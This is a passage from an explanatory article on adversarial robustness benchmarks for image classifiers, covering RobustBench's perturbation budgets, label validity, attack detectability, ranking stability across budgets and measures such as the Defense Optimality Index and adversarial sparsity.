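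Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model, and the image often clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

So some images lose their true label at 8/255, although RobustBench's rationale requires that none do. Most seem to keep it. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on only three people, who knew the purpose of the study, and because CIFAR-10's tiny pictures are hard to label even without an attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones. Perhaps a third of their mistakes on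 the attacked images therefore had nothing to do with the attack.

If the estimate is roughly right, a model could sensibly aim for at most about 90%, so the leader's 73.71% is closer to the maximum than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted, by extrapolating from their training runs, that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and data.

They suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score to 79.49%. That score is hard to compare with other models' scores because all 727 images were ones their model had failed on. Removing them could only help it, while another model may have labelled some of them correctly. For a fair comparison, people would need to inspect the attacked images for each model separately.

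The same budget can produce very different pictures on different models, so each model needs its own inspection. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacks of 16/255 on an ordinary network looked like faint noise. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* found that ImageNet pictures attacked at 16/255 seemed to have parts of other objects superimposed on them. *Adversarial Training for Free!* shows CIFAR-10 images attacked at 30/255 that resemble the wrong class. The last two papers used adversarially trained models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

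A plausible explanation is that faint noise does not fool robust models, so an attacker has to alter the features that people rely on too. If so, the ceiling drops as models improve, and a budget that was too small to change an image's correct label in attacks on 2017 models may be large enough to do so in attacks on the best model of 2024. ImageNet's smaller budget probably causes fewer such problems, but Bartoldson and colleagues do not establish how large the effect is on other benchmarks.

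### Is an attack at 8/255 realistic?

A different complaint is that attacks at 8/255 would be easy to detect in practice. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, attacked it in several ways, and tried to detect the attacked images with a simple detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break each colour channel into coarse and fine patterns. A logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, then learns to separate attacked images from clean ones by the strength of each pattern. This version of the detector is called black-box because it uses only the image and not the network.

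Their measure is the share of images on which an attack both fools the network and escapes the detector. AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network on every image but escaped the detector on only 7% of them. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which are minimum-norm attacks like FAB, had far higher shares.

| Attack | Fools the network | Fools it undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 7.0% |
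| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 15.7% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.4% | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.4% | 24.8% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 54.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 54.3% |

Against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the detector does no better than random guessing, which would miss about half of all attacks. Lorenz and colleagues report a combined score for misses and false alarms, which implies that the detector also wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images in the AutoAttack test, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

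The same kind of detector did worse at ImageNet's budget of 4/255. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 pixels, it missed 42% of AutoAttack's images. A white-box version, which also uses the network's internal features, missed under 2%.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, but an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. PGD-style attacks tend to use most of it even when a fraction would do, and that seems to make them detectable. In their 2021 paper, Lorenz and colleagues tested the detector on each part of AutoAttack separately, keeping the budget at 8/255 throughout. On a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 50, the detector scored 94 and 91 against the two PGD variants but only 60 against FAB. The difference must therefore come from how the attacks use the budget.

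The detector was also trained on examples of the same attack it was tested against, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. An adaptive attack would search for changes that fool both the network and the detector, so the 7% figure is probably too low for a determined attacker.

Detecting a perturbation also doesn't show that it changed the image's correct label. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack pushes images past reasonable class boundaries even at lower budgets, but a Fourier detector can't establish that, since it may pick up patterns that no person would notice.

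Finally, their target was an undefended network, which AutoAttack can fool on most images by changing pixel values by a single step. Fooling robust models usually requires larger changes, which might be easier to detect. The 2021 paper lists combining detection with adversarial training as an open question. The experiments are decent evidence that an attacker who uses the full 8/255 is easy to catch if the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. They provide little evidence about the leaderboard's order, because they compare attacks on one undefended network rather than comparing robust models.

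## Does the ranking of robust classifiers change with the budget?

The ranking does change with the budget, but mostly among models whose scores are already close. The largest reversals come from experiments on small networks, some of them tested far beyond the budget they were trained for. Across 30 published defences, the order at the benchmark budget is nearly the same as the order by the whole robustness curve.

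### Five small networks on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues tested whether reversals happen with real networks. They took five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained and published, all small, with the same architecture of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One had standard training, one had adversarial training, and three were trained with methods designed to make robustness provable. One of these methods, KW, trains a network on a provable bound on its error under attack. The other two are forms of MMR, which pushes the network's decision boundaries away from the training images. One form combines MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, covers two norms at once.

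Risse and colleagues attacked the whole test set with PGD. They report errors, which the table converts to robust accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, going from 5 points ahead of KW to 19 points behind. Four of the six pairs of methods change order between these two budgets. Only one of these pairs, adversarial training and MMR-UNIV, changes order after 4/255, and the two are one point apart at 8/255.

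The experiment is a weak guide to today's leaderboards. The best of these networks scores 27% at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% in 2017. The network that combines MMR with adversarial training was built for a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the largest in the table. PGD with default settings can also overestimate robustness, more for some networks than for others. But the reversal between adversarial training and KW is probably real. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point, and to explain the gap at 8/255, PGD would have to overestimate KW's accuracy by 19 points more than that of the adversarially trained network.

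### What a reversal requires

When two models change places, their robustness curves cross. The margin distributions show what has to happen between two budgets:

lead at the larger budget = lead at the smaller budget − (share of images the leader loses in between − share its rival loses in between)

Adversarial training leads KW by 5 points at 1/255. Between 1/255 and 4/255 it loses 30 points and KW loses 14, so at 4/255 it trails KW by 11. A large lead can therefore reverse over a small change of budget only if many of the leader's images have distances between the two budgets.

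Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking of two classifiers can be made to flip between any two disjoint sets of budgets, provided both sets are finite. Their proof uses points on a line and two classifiers that each split the line at one boundary, the first far to the left and the second far to the right. No point lies between the two boundaries, so both classifiers label every point correctly. For a point just left of the left boundary, a small perturbation changes the first classifier's label, but only a large one changes the second's. The reverse holds for a point just right of the right boundary.

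Suppose the first set of budgets is 2 and 6, and the second is 4 and 8. One point is at distance 1 from the left boundary, two are at distance 3 from the right boundary, two are at distance 5 from the left boundary, and two are at distance 7 from the right boundary. The table counts the points each classifier gets wrong.

| Budget | First classifier's failures | Second classifier's failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
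| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

The two models switch places every time, but the lead is never more than one point. This small margin is partly unavoidable. Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so two models can switch places many times only if the leads are small. The theorem shows that the ranking at one budget isn't guaranteed to hold at others, but it gives no reason to expect frequent large reversals.

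### Crossings below the benchmark budget

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues found a reversal between real models before Risse and colleagues did. They plotted curves for 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were networks that their developers had trained at 8/255, one with ordinary PGD adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant of it.

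The PGD network is more accurate on clean images, 87.3% to 84.9%. At 8/255, under an attack very similar to PGD, TRADES leads 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES is still ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255), so the curves cross at least twice, even though both models had the same training budget. The second crossing matters little in practice because it may not come until well above the benchmark budget, and at 38/255 no classifier can be robustly correct on both images in CIFAR-10's closest pair from different classes.

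Crossings like the first are very common. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero, so if one model has the higher clean accuracy and another has the higher benchmark score, their curves must cross somewhere in between. This happens in five of the ten pairs among the top five models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, and in two of the ten pairs in the CIFAR-10 top five. The fourth-place ImageNet model has a clean accuracy almost 3 points above the leader's, but that advantage disappears at some budget below 4/255.

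Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for an artificial task that shows how such a crossing can arise. Every example has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the label, say, 90% of the time. It also has many noisy weak features, each shifted towards the label by a small amount η on average. A classifier that averages enough weak features is almost always right on clean data, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 2η makes it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time until the budget reaches 1. The averaging classifier is therefore more accurate than the strong-feature classifier at a budget of zero, but soon becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

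Liang and colleagues suggest reading the well-known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the same way, as a difference in the budgets at which models are most robust. This seems helpful, because a developer who gives up some clean accuracy for a better benchmark score is trading accuracy at a budget of zero for accuracy at the benchmark's budget.

Different budgets can also lead researchers to opposite conclusions about families of models. In 2021, one study found transformers more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks, while another found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute the conflict to the studies' different budgets. They cite this conflict as one reason for using robustness curves as the main measure in their comparison of 55 ImageNet models. Such studies often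 differ in their attacks and models too, so the budget may not fully explain the conflict.

### Fitting to the training budget

A network can also do well at a budget because its developers trained it for that budget. If an image fails at a distance just inside the training budget, adversarial training increases that distance. Once the distance exceeds the budget, the training attack no longer succeeds, and training does little to increase the distance further. Many images can then have failure distances just above the training budget, so the robustness curve stays fairly high up to that point and falls steeply after it.

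Risse and colleagues found a possible sign of overfitting to the chosen budget. They plotted curves for four networks trained with MMR and adversarial training, each on a different dataset. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, both bend at about 0.1, the budget used in training. They don't mention a similar bend for CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. They note that plotting the curve can reveal overfitting but not prevent it.

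We would also expect a bend if training had worked as intended and nothing had increased the distances further, so a bend alone doesn't show that anyone designed a model to do well on the test. Either way, if the training and test budgets are the same, the benchmark score will look better than the rest of the curve.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1 and again at 0.2, then tested each version at both budgets with PGD.

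| Training budget | Clean | Robust at 0.1 | Robust at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

These two networks are only 2.3 points apart at a budget of 0.1, but 60 points apart at 0.2. For the first network, about 65% of the test images have a distance to the nearest adversarial example that falls between the two budgets, compared with 7% for the second. The order doesn't reverse between 0.1 and 0.2, but a benchmark at 0.1 alone wouldn't show how much the gap widens.

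The second network's 68.2% could be too high. Durgule found that the gradient's direction changed much more between successive early steps of the attack on this network than on the other (an average cosine similarity of 0.20 against 0.76, where 1 means the same direction). An attack that follows such gradients may search less effectively, and Durgule recommends AutoAttack as a further check. But only a very large error could explain a gap of 60 points. The result also fits what *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had found about training at a single budget.

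The effect on a leaderboard depends on how much its models' training differs. If all the models are trained at the benchmark's budget, they have the same advantage there, and that advantage is less likely to affect their order. A model trained for a larger budget is at a disadvantage if the extra robustness lowers its accuracy at the benchmark's budget. Durgule's second network showed no such loss at 0.1, but Fashion-MNIST is an easy dataset.

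### Thirty defences over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues provide better evidence about the kind of model that appears on leaderboards. They measured curves for 30 published defences, most of them from RobustBench. Twenty were tested on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. For every image, they ran several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation, which gives the whole curve without a preset budget.

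To rank the models, they introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which compares each model with an imaginary one called the defence frontier. For each image, the frontier's distance is the largest that any model in the pool achieves.

DOI = area under the model's robustness curve ÷ area under the frontier's curve

Suppose there are two models and two images. Model A's distances are 2 and 10, and model B's are 6 and 4. The frontier uses the larger distance for each image, 6 and 10. The area under a curve is the mean distance, so the areas are 6 for A, 5 for B and 8 for the frontier. A's DOI is 6/8, or 75%, and B's is 5/8, or 62.5%.

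All models on a dataset share the same frontier, so ranking them by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. A new model that is unusually robust on some images would lower the DOI of every other model without changing their order.

The table compares the DOI with AutoAttack scores on the same ImageNet images. The labels are those used by Scionis and colleagues.

| ImageNet model | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Rank by score | DOI | Rank by DOI |
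| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3 | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| I9 | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| I10 | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0% | 2 |
| I4 | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5% | 3 |
| I2 | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9% | 6 |
| I1 | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1% | 5 |
| I8 | 39.1% | 7 | 61.9% | 7 |
| I6 | 32.2% | 8 | 50.9% | 8 |
| I7 | 29.5% | 9 | 44.6% | 9 |
| I5 | 27.7% | 10 | 43.7% | 10 |

The biggest change is I3's fall from first place to fourth. But I3 leads I9 by only one image out of 1,000 under AutoAttack, and with that many images, each of the top four scores has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. The AutoAttack scores therefore do not establish that I3 was ahead to begin with.

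On CIFAR-10, ranking the models by DOI gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores at 8/255. Under DOI, C6 (66.5% at 8/255) rises from third to first, passing C4 and C19 (both 67.8%), and C17 (62.5%) passes C20 (64.8%). The other 15 models keep their order, except that DOI separates some ties. Three of the tied models score 0.0% at 8/255, but their DOIs range from 1.3% to 13.5%.

The DOI has sampling error too. Liang and colleagues measured distances for one CIFAR-10 model and found a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022. For a model on a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.028 and 0.016. If Scionis and colleagues' models have a similar spread, the 95% interval for a mean distance over 1,000 images is roughly ±5% of its value on CIFAR-10 and ±4% on ImageNet. C6's mean distance is 5% larger than C4's, and C17's is 3% larger than C20's, so those two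 reversals could be due to chance. I9's is 12% larger than I3's, which is harder to attribute to chance, so I3 and I9 are a good example of models with practically equal scores and different curves.

### Why every ImageNet model moves

Scionis and colleagues stress that the rankings are unstable. When they recomputed the AutoAttack order at ten budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two ranks. This is hard to reconcile at first with how close the DOI order is to the benchmark's.

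The ranking changes largely because ranks exaggerate small differences. Even at 4/255, I3 would drop two ranks if it failed on ten more images. At very small budgets, the order approaches that of clean accuracy, where robust models are often close together. At very large budgets, the order depends on the few images that models still classify correctly. Because the DOI is based on area, leads at either end of the curve have little effect on it if they are small or cover a short range of budgets.

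However, near ties don't explain every change in rank. At 4/255, the models closest to I8 score 6.1 points above it and 6.9 points below it, so I8 can only change rank by trading places with a model that the benchmark separates from it quite clearly.

Readers of the leaderboard might worry most about models that stay ahead up to the benchmark's budget and then collapse. Scionis and colleagues report just one L-infinity pair, I1 and I3, whose order reverses only beyond that budget. I3 has a clear lead of 8.7 points at 4/255, but its mean distance is only about 1% larger than I1's because I1 overtakes it at larger budgets. I3 is therefore the better choice against attacks of up to 4/255, but not against considerably stronger ones.

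There may be more such pairs. C6 trails C4 and C19 at 8/255 but has a larger area under its curve, so it must be ahead of them at other budgets. The same is true of I9, I10 and I4 against I3, and of I1 against I2. Either these pairs also cross below the benchmark budget, or the list of reversals beyond it is incomplete. The DOI alone isn't enough to tell which, because it gives the total area but not the budgets at which a model gained it.

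### Which pairs change places?

The 30 models form 230 pairs that share a dataset and have different AutoAttack scores at the benchmark budget. The DOI ranks 223 of these pairs (97%) in the same order as AutoAttack, and the seven exceptions are all close pairs.

| Gap at the benchmark budget | Pairs | Opposite order by DOI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points or less | 24 | 7 |
| More than 3 points | 206 | 0 |

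These counts are a little rough because the pairs overlap and three of the seven exceptions involve I3. The pool also contains some very weak models that almost any measure would rank below the strong ones, which raises the overall rate of agreement. The contrast between close and distant pairs is still striking. It makes sense because a small difference in how fast two curves fall can reverse a small lead, while reversing a large one requires many images with distances in the right range.

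Neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often well under a point apart, so changing the benchmark's budget would probably change the order of many neighbours but not of most models that are 10 points apart.

The DOI can also agree with the score when the order reverses at some budgets, as it does for I1 and I3. The 97% measures how well one budget predicts the order of the mean distances, not the chance that a model stays ahead at every budget. Reversals in the stricter sense are more common, since every pair of models with opposite orders in clean and robust accuracy has one.

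Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between two defences according to the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. For some pairs, the choice is the same whichever part matters. C6's measured curve lies above C9's at every perturbation size, and at 8/255 C6 scores 66.5% and C9 scores 35.5%. For I1 and I3, however, the choice depends on how large an attack the user expects.

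## Why do standard classifiers score near zero, and what does the zero hide?

Standard classifiers score near zero because an L-infinity attack can change every value in an image at once. Each change has a tiny effect, but thousands of them together easily overcome the margin by which the correct label outscores the others. On most images the benchmark allows changes several times larger than the attack needs, so standard classifiers with quite different margins get almost the same score.

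### How thousands of small effects add up

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, or raw score. Its logit gap on an image is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The classifier is right when the gap is above zero, so an attacker tries to push the gap down to zero.

The gradient of the gap lists how quickly the gap changes as each pixel value changes. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i, a small perturbation δ changes the gap by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … and so on through all the values. An attacker with budget ε does best by moving every value by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the gap. Value i then lowers the gap by ε|gᵢ|, and all the values together lower it by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. The gap reaches zero when this reduction equals the gap itself, which gives

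minimal adversarial distance ≈ logit gap ÷ L1 norm of the gap's gradient

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a gap of 2 on some image, and the gap's gradient has a mean absolute value of 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. By this linear estimate, changing a single value from 0 to 1 would typically move the gap by only 0.3. But an attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. The gradient's L1 norm is 3,072 × 0.3 = 921.6, so the distance is 2 ÷ 921.6 ≈ 0.0022, or about 0.55/255, which is roughly half a step on the 0–255 scale.

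Random noise is far less effective because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the gradients have the same absolute value, randomly moving each value up or down by 0.55/255 typically changes the gap by 0.0022 × 0.3 × √3,072 ≈ 0.04, about 2% of what the attacker needs. The noise would have to be about 55 times larger, around 31/255, for a typical change to match the gap. This is why a network can classify a visibly grainy photograph correctly and still fail on an invisible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially this argument in 2014.

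The runner-up class is not always the easiest target. Suppose the runner-up has a gap of 2 and an L1 norm of 922, as above, while a third class has a gap of 3 and an L1 norm of 2,000. The third class is closer, at a distance of 0.38/255. Applying the formula correctly therefore means computing the distance for every wrong class and taking the smallest.

High confidence doesn't increase the distance either. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the classifier look much more certain, but it also multiplies both the gap and the gradient by 10, so the distance stays the same. To reach a distance of 8/255 with a gap of 2, the classifier would need a gradient with an L1 norm of about 64, which means a mean absolute value of about 0.02 instead of 0.3.

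The formula is approximate because the gradient changes as the image changes. Scionis and colleagues use this kind of estimate as the starting radius for one of their attacks. The attack then shrinks the radius each time it finds a misclassified image and expands it otherwise.

### How far the benchmark overshoots

Measured distances are about as small as the formula suggests. In detection experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on most images with pixel changes of a single step, an eighth of the benchmark budget.

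The mismatch is worse on ImageNet. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, attacked a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images. With a budget of 0.0006, or about 0.15/255, their attack reduced its accuracy to 37.0%. More than 60% of the images, including those the network already misclassified, therefore have distances of about 0.15/255 or less. The ImageNet benchmark budget of 4/255 is 26 times as large.

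The formula partly explains why ImageNet networks are more fragile. A typical ImageNet network takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. If the gap and the mean absolute gradient stayed the same, the distances would be 49 times smaller. The typical distance for this ResNet-50 seems to be several times smaller than for the CIFAR-10 network, but probably not 49 times. That would make sense if each value mattered less in a larger picture, although a comparison of two networks with different designs is weak evidence.

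A test so hard that everyone scores near the bottom has a floor effect. It can't distinguish between test-takers, even if they differ a lot in ability. The toy models P and Q were an example, since they tied at 0% despite very different distances.

Scores slightly above zero aren't much more informative than zero about the typical image. If one standard classifier scores 2% and another scores 4%, the second has more images that are unusually far from their nearest adversarial example. Either model could be more fragile on the rest.

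RobustBench is meant to rank robust models, and its perturbation budget separates their scores well, so the near-zero scores of standard classifiers do little harm there. They become a problem when researchers use the same test to compare models that were not trained to be robust.

### 326 ImageNet models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) encountered near-zero robustness scores in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compared 326 publicly available ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. Only a small minority of the models had been adversarially trained.

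They used FGSM and ten-step PGD as their main tests because AutoAttack broke almost every model. FGSM takes a single full-size gradient step. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255, twice RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, and the PGD perturbations may have exceeded it because the printed formula has no projection. They divided the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy and took the geometric mean. For example, a model that keeps 36% of its correct answers under FGSM and 4% under PGD scores √(0.36 × 0.04) = 0.12.

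The mean score was 0.20 (standard deviation 0.11). Under AutoAttack, the mean share of correct answers that survived was 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Hesse and colleagues call this fairly high but note that the order of the models changes substantially.

The AutoAttack budget was probably smaller than 8/255. Adversarially trained models averaged 0.52 under FGSM and PGD but 0.68 under AutoAttack, and the same models can't score that much higher against a stronger set of attacks unless its budget is smaller. RobustBench's 4/255 would fit, since one of the study's adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B networks keeps 73% of its correct answers under AutoAttack, and the larger ConvNeXt-L on RobustBench's ImageNet board keeps 75% at 4/255. If so, the standard models collapsed under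 AutoAttack at only half the 8/255 budget.

The floor also distorts any overall score that includes robustness. Hesse and colleagues rank models by how many standard deviations they are above or below the average on each quality, and give adversarial robustness one eighteenth of the total weight. With the AutoAttack figures, an adversarially trained model that scores 0.72 is (0.72 − 0.04) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 23 standard deviations above average. At one eighteenth weight, that adds about 1.3 to its overall score, and the best overall score in the study is 1.45. The top five models are all adversarially trained when the study uses AutoAttack, and none are when it uses FGSM and PGD. Hesse and colleagues point out that different weights would easily fix this.

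### Why a weaker attack is a poor remedy

Replacing AutoAttack with FGSM and PGD spread out the models' scores, but some of that spread reflects how well the attacks worked rather than how robust the models are. The table shows the average share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack, first for standard models and then for the comparison group. Each row uses its own set of networks.

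| Comparison group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A1 training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Semi-supervised | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Vision-language | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

A1 is a recipe for training ordinary classifiers without adversarial examples. It runs for 600 passes over the training images and uses techniques such as data augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Under FGSM and PGD, the A1 models look nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones, but under AutoAttack they keep 5% of their correct answers, compared with 68% for the adversarially trained models.

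Hesse and colleagues suggest that the better training increases the distance between images and decision boundaries, but that can't account for a score of 0.47. If nearly half of the correctly classified images had distances above 8/255, they would survive AutoAttack at 8/255 or any smaller budget. Almost none of them did, so FGSM and PGD must have missed adversarial examples. The most likely reason is gradient masking. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which may be a poor guide when the network was trained with a different loss.

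Hesse and colleagues say that AutoAttack would change almost none of their conclusions. This is true of the direction of the A1 effect, since both tests show an improvement, but not of its size. A reader who saw only the FGSM and PGD scores might make the serious mistake of choosing an A1 model over an adversarially trained one.

The AutoAttack result doesn't prove that the A1 recipe is useless. The typical distance could have doubled from 0.15/255 to 0.3/255 without affecting the score at a budget of several steps of 1/255. Similarly, the higher scores of self-supervised and semi-supervised training under FGSM and PGD could reflect larger distances or weaker attacks, and the benchmark budget is too far beyond those distances for AutoAttack to show which.

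### A smaller budget with a strong attack

The better remedy is to keep the strong attack and reduce the budget until the models' scores spread out. Robust accuracy is as well defined at 0.5/255 as at 8/255. Accuracy under a weak attack depends on the attack as well as the model, and the A1 models show how much that dependence can differ between models.

Brendel and colleagues compared attacks by giving each network its own budget, chosen so that the best attack would leave it with roughly 50% accuracy. Attacks are hard to compare when every score is near zero or near the clean accuracy. The budgets ranged from 0.33 for an adversarially trained MNIST network to 0.0006 for the standard ResNet-50. To compare models instead, one would use the same small budget for all of them.

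If anything, the quality of the attack matters more at a small budget. At a budget of 0.0006, PGD left the standard ResNet-50 with 51.0% accuracy, 14 points more than the attack by Brendel and colleagues did, even though they had tuned PGD's settings extensively. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the same two attacks differed by only 0.1 points. An evaluator who runs ordinary PGD at a tiny budget could therefore still rank standard models wrongly.

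A logit-pairing model in the same experiment shows that a small perturbation budget can give an informative score where a larger one gives nearly zero. The model's claimed accuracy on small ImageNet pictures was 27.9% at 16/255, but an outside evaluation reduced this to 0.6%. At 0.0015, or about 0.4/255, the model kept 42.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. This is too weak to count as a real defence, but the score could be compared with an undefended network's.

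Standard models differ at small budgets. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives results for four standard networks trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at a budget of 0.25 | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 57.5% | 69% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 41.4% | 50% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 51.4% | 64% |
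| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 58% |

The models' clean accuracies differ by at most about 4 points, but their accuracies under attack differ by up to 16. VGG-16 is second on clean images and last under attack. The attack budget of 0.25 is almost certainly measured in the Euclidean norm, because in the L-infinity norm it would be about 64/255, which would leave standard networks with no accuracy. The results show that a small budget can separate standard models, but not how those models would rank under L-infinity attacks.

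An older paper, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), compared L-infinity distances for 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017. Each distance was the size of the smallest perturbation found that made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. Networks of the same family had similar distances, whatever their size. AlexNet, one of the oldest and least accurate, was the most robust.

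Su and colleagues then fitted a line to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

distance ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

AlexNet's error rate is 43.1%, which gives a distance of about 0.038, or 9.6/255. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18, has an error rate of 17.3%, which gives about 0.011, or 2.8/255. These distances are much larger than the ones above because forcing one particular label out of a thousand is harder than causing any mistake. AlexNet's distance is more than three times NASNet's.

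Su and colleagues left out the images that each network already got wrong, so AlexNet's average came from a smaller and perhaps easier set of pictures. To check whether this explained the result, they repeated the experiment on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and found the same pattern. However, the fitted line describes only the six best networks. One small MobileNet was about as inaccurate as AlexNet but was among the most fragile.

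The evidence on accuracy and robustness conflicts. Su and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy generally comes with smaller distances. Hesse and colleagues find the opposite among their 326 models, with a positive rank correlation of 0.44 between clean accuracy and their FGSM and PGD score. The newer study covers far more models, and much more recent ones, but the older one measured distances directly, and the newer study's score can mislead, as the A1 models show. VGG networks are also among the most robust for their accuracy in the 2018 comparison and the least robust in the 2025 table, though the norms, attacks and training data all differ. Resolving the conflict would require testing current models with a strong attack at small L-infinity budgets.

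### How common are the harmful perturbations?

A score of zero hides the number of harmful perturbations as well as their distance from the image. Two classifiers can both fail on an image at 8/255 even though one has far more perturbations that cause the failure. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, give the example of a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. The defence would still score 0%, because one harmful perturbation is enough for a failure.

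They propose a measure called adversarial sparsity. For the L-infinity norm, it considers only perturbations that use the whole budget, so that each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values goes either up or down by 8/255. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Choose "up" or "down" at random for every value, and put the values in a random order.
2. Let the attacker reset only the first m values in that order. All the others keep their random settings.
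3. Find the smallest m for which the attacker can make the classifier fail.
4. Repeat this with 100 random draws and average the results.

Sparsity is the average m. The rarer harmful perturbations are, the more values the attacker needs to control to find one near a random starting point. Olivier and Raj estimate the smallest m with a restricted form of PGD and a binary search, then average over 1,000 images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

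The table shows their results for versions of ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. All versions except the last have 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Training or defence | Clean accuracy | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CutMix (pastes a patch of one image into another) | 94.6% | 50.8 |
| Plain | 88.0% | 56.8 |
| Random cropping and resizing | 93.7% | 64.0 |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 93.8% | 71.1 |
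| JPEG compression before classifying | 77.1% | 80.9 |
| RICAP (joins crops of four images) | 92.2% | 105 |
| Adversarial training | 81.0% | 277 |

An attacker who controls about 57 of the 3,072 values, fewer than 2%, can typically fool the plain network if the remaining values carry random noise of 8/255. Against the network trained with RICAP, the attacker needs to control almost twice as many values.

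Sampling error is small enough to trust the larger differences. For the plain network, the standard deviation across images is 52.8, so an average over 1,000 images has a 95% interval of about ±3. RICAP's lead over the plain network is 15 times that margin. CutMix's deficit of 6 is less certain. When Olivier and Raj applied CutMix to only half of the training images, the sparsity was 57.0, almost the same as for the plain network.

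### How to read a sparsity value

Sparsity depends roughly on the logarithm of k, the number of harmful perturbations. If these were scattered at random among all the possible perturbations, the sparsity would be roughly 3,072 − log₂ k, so every doubling of k would lower it by about 1. The imaginary defence that removes 99% of harmful perturbations would raise the sparsity by only about 7. RICAP's gain of 48 would correspond to dividing k by roughly 300 trillion.

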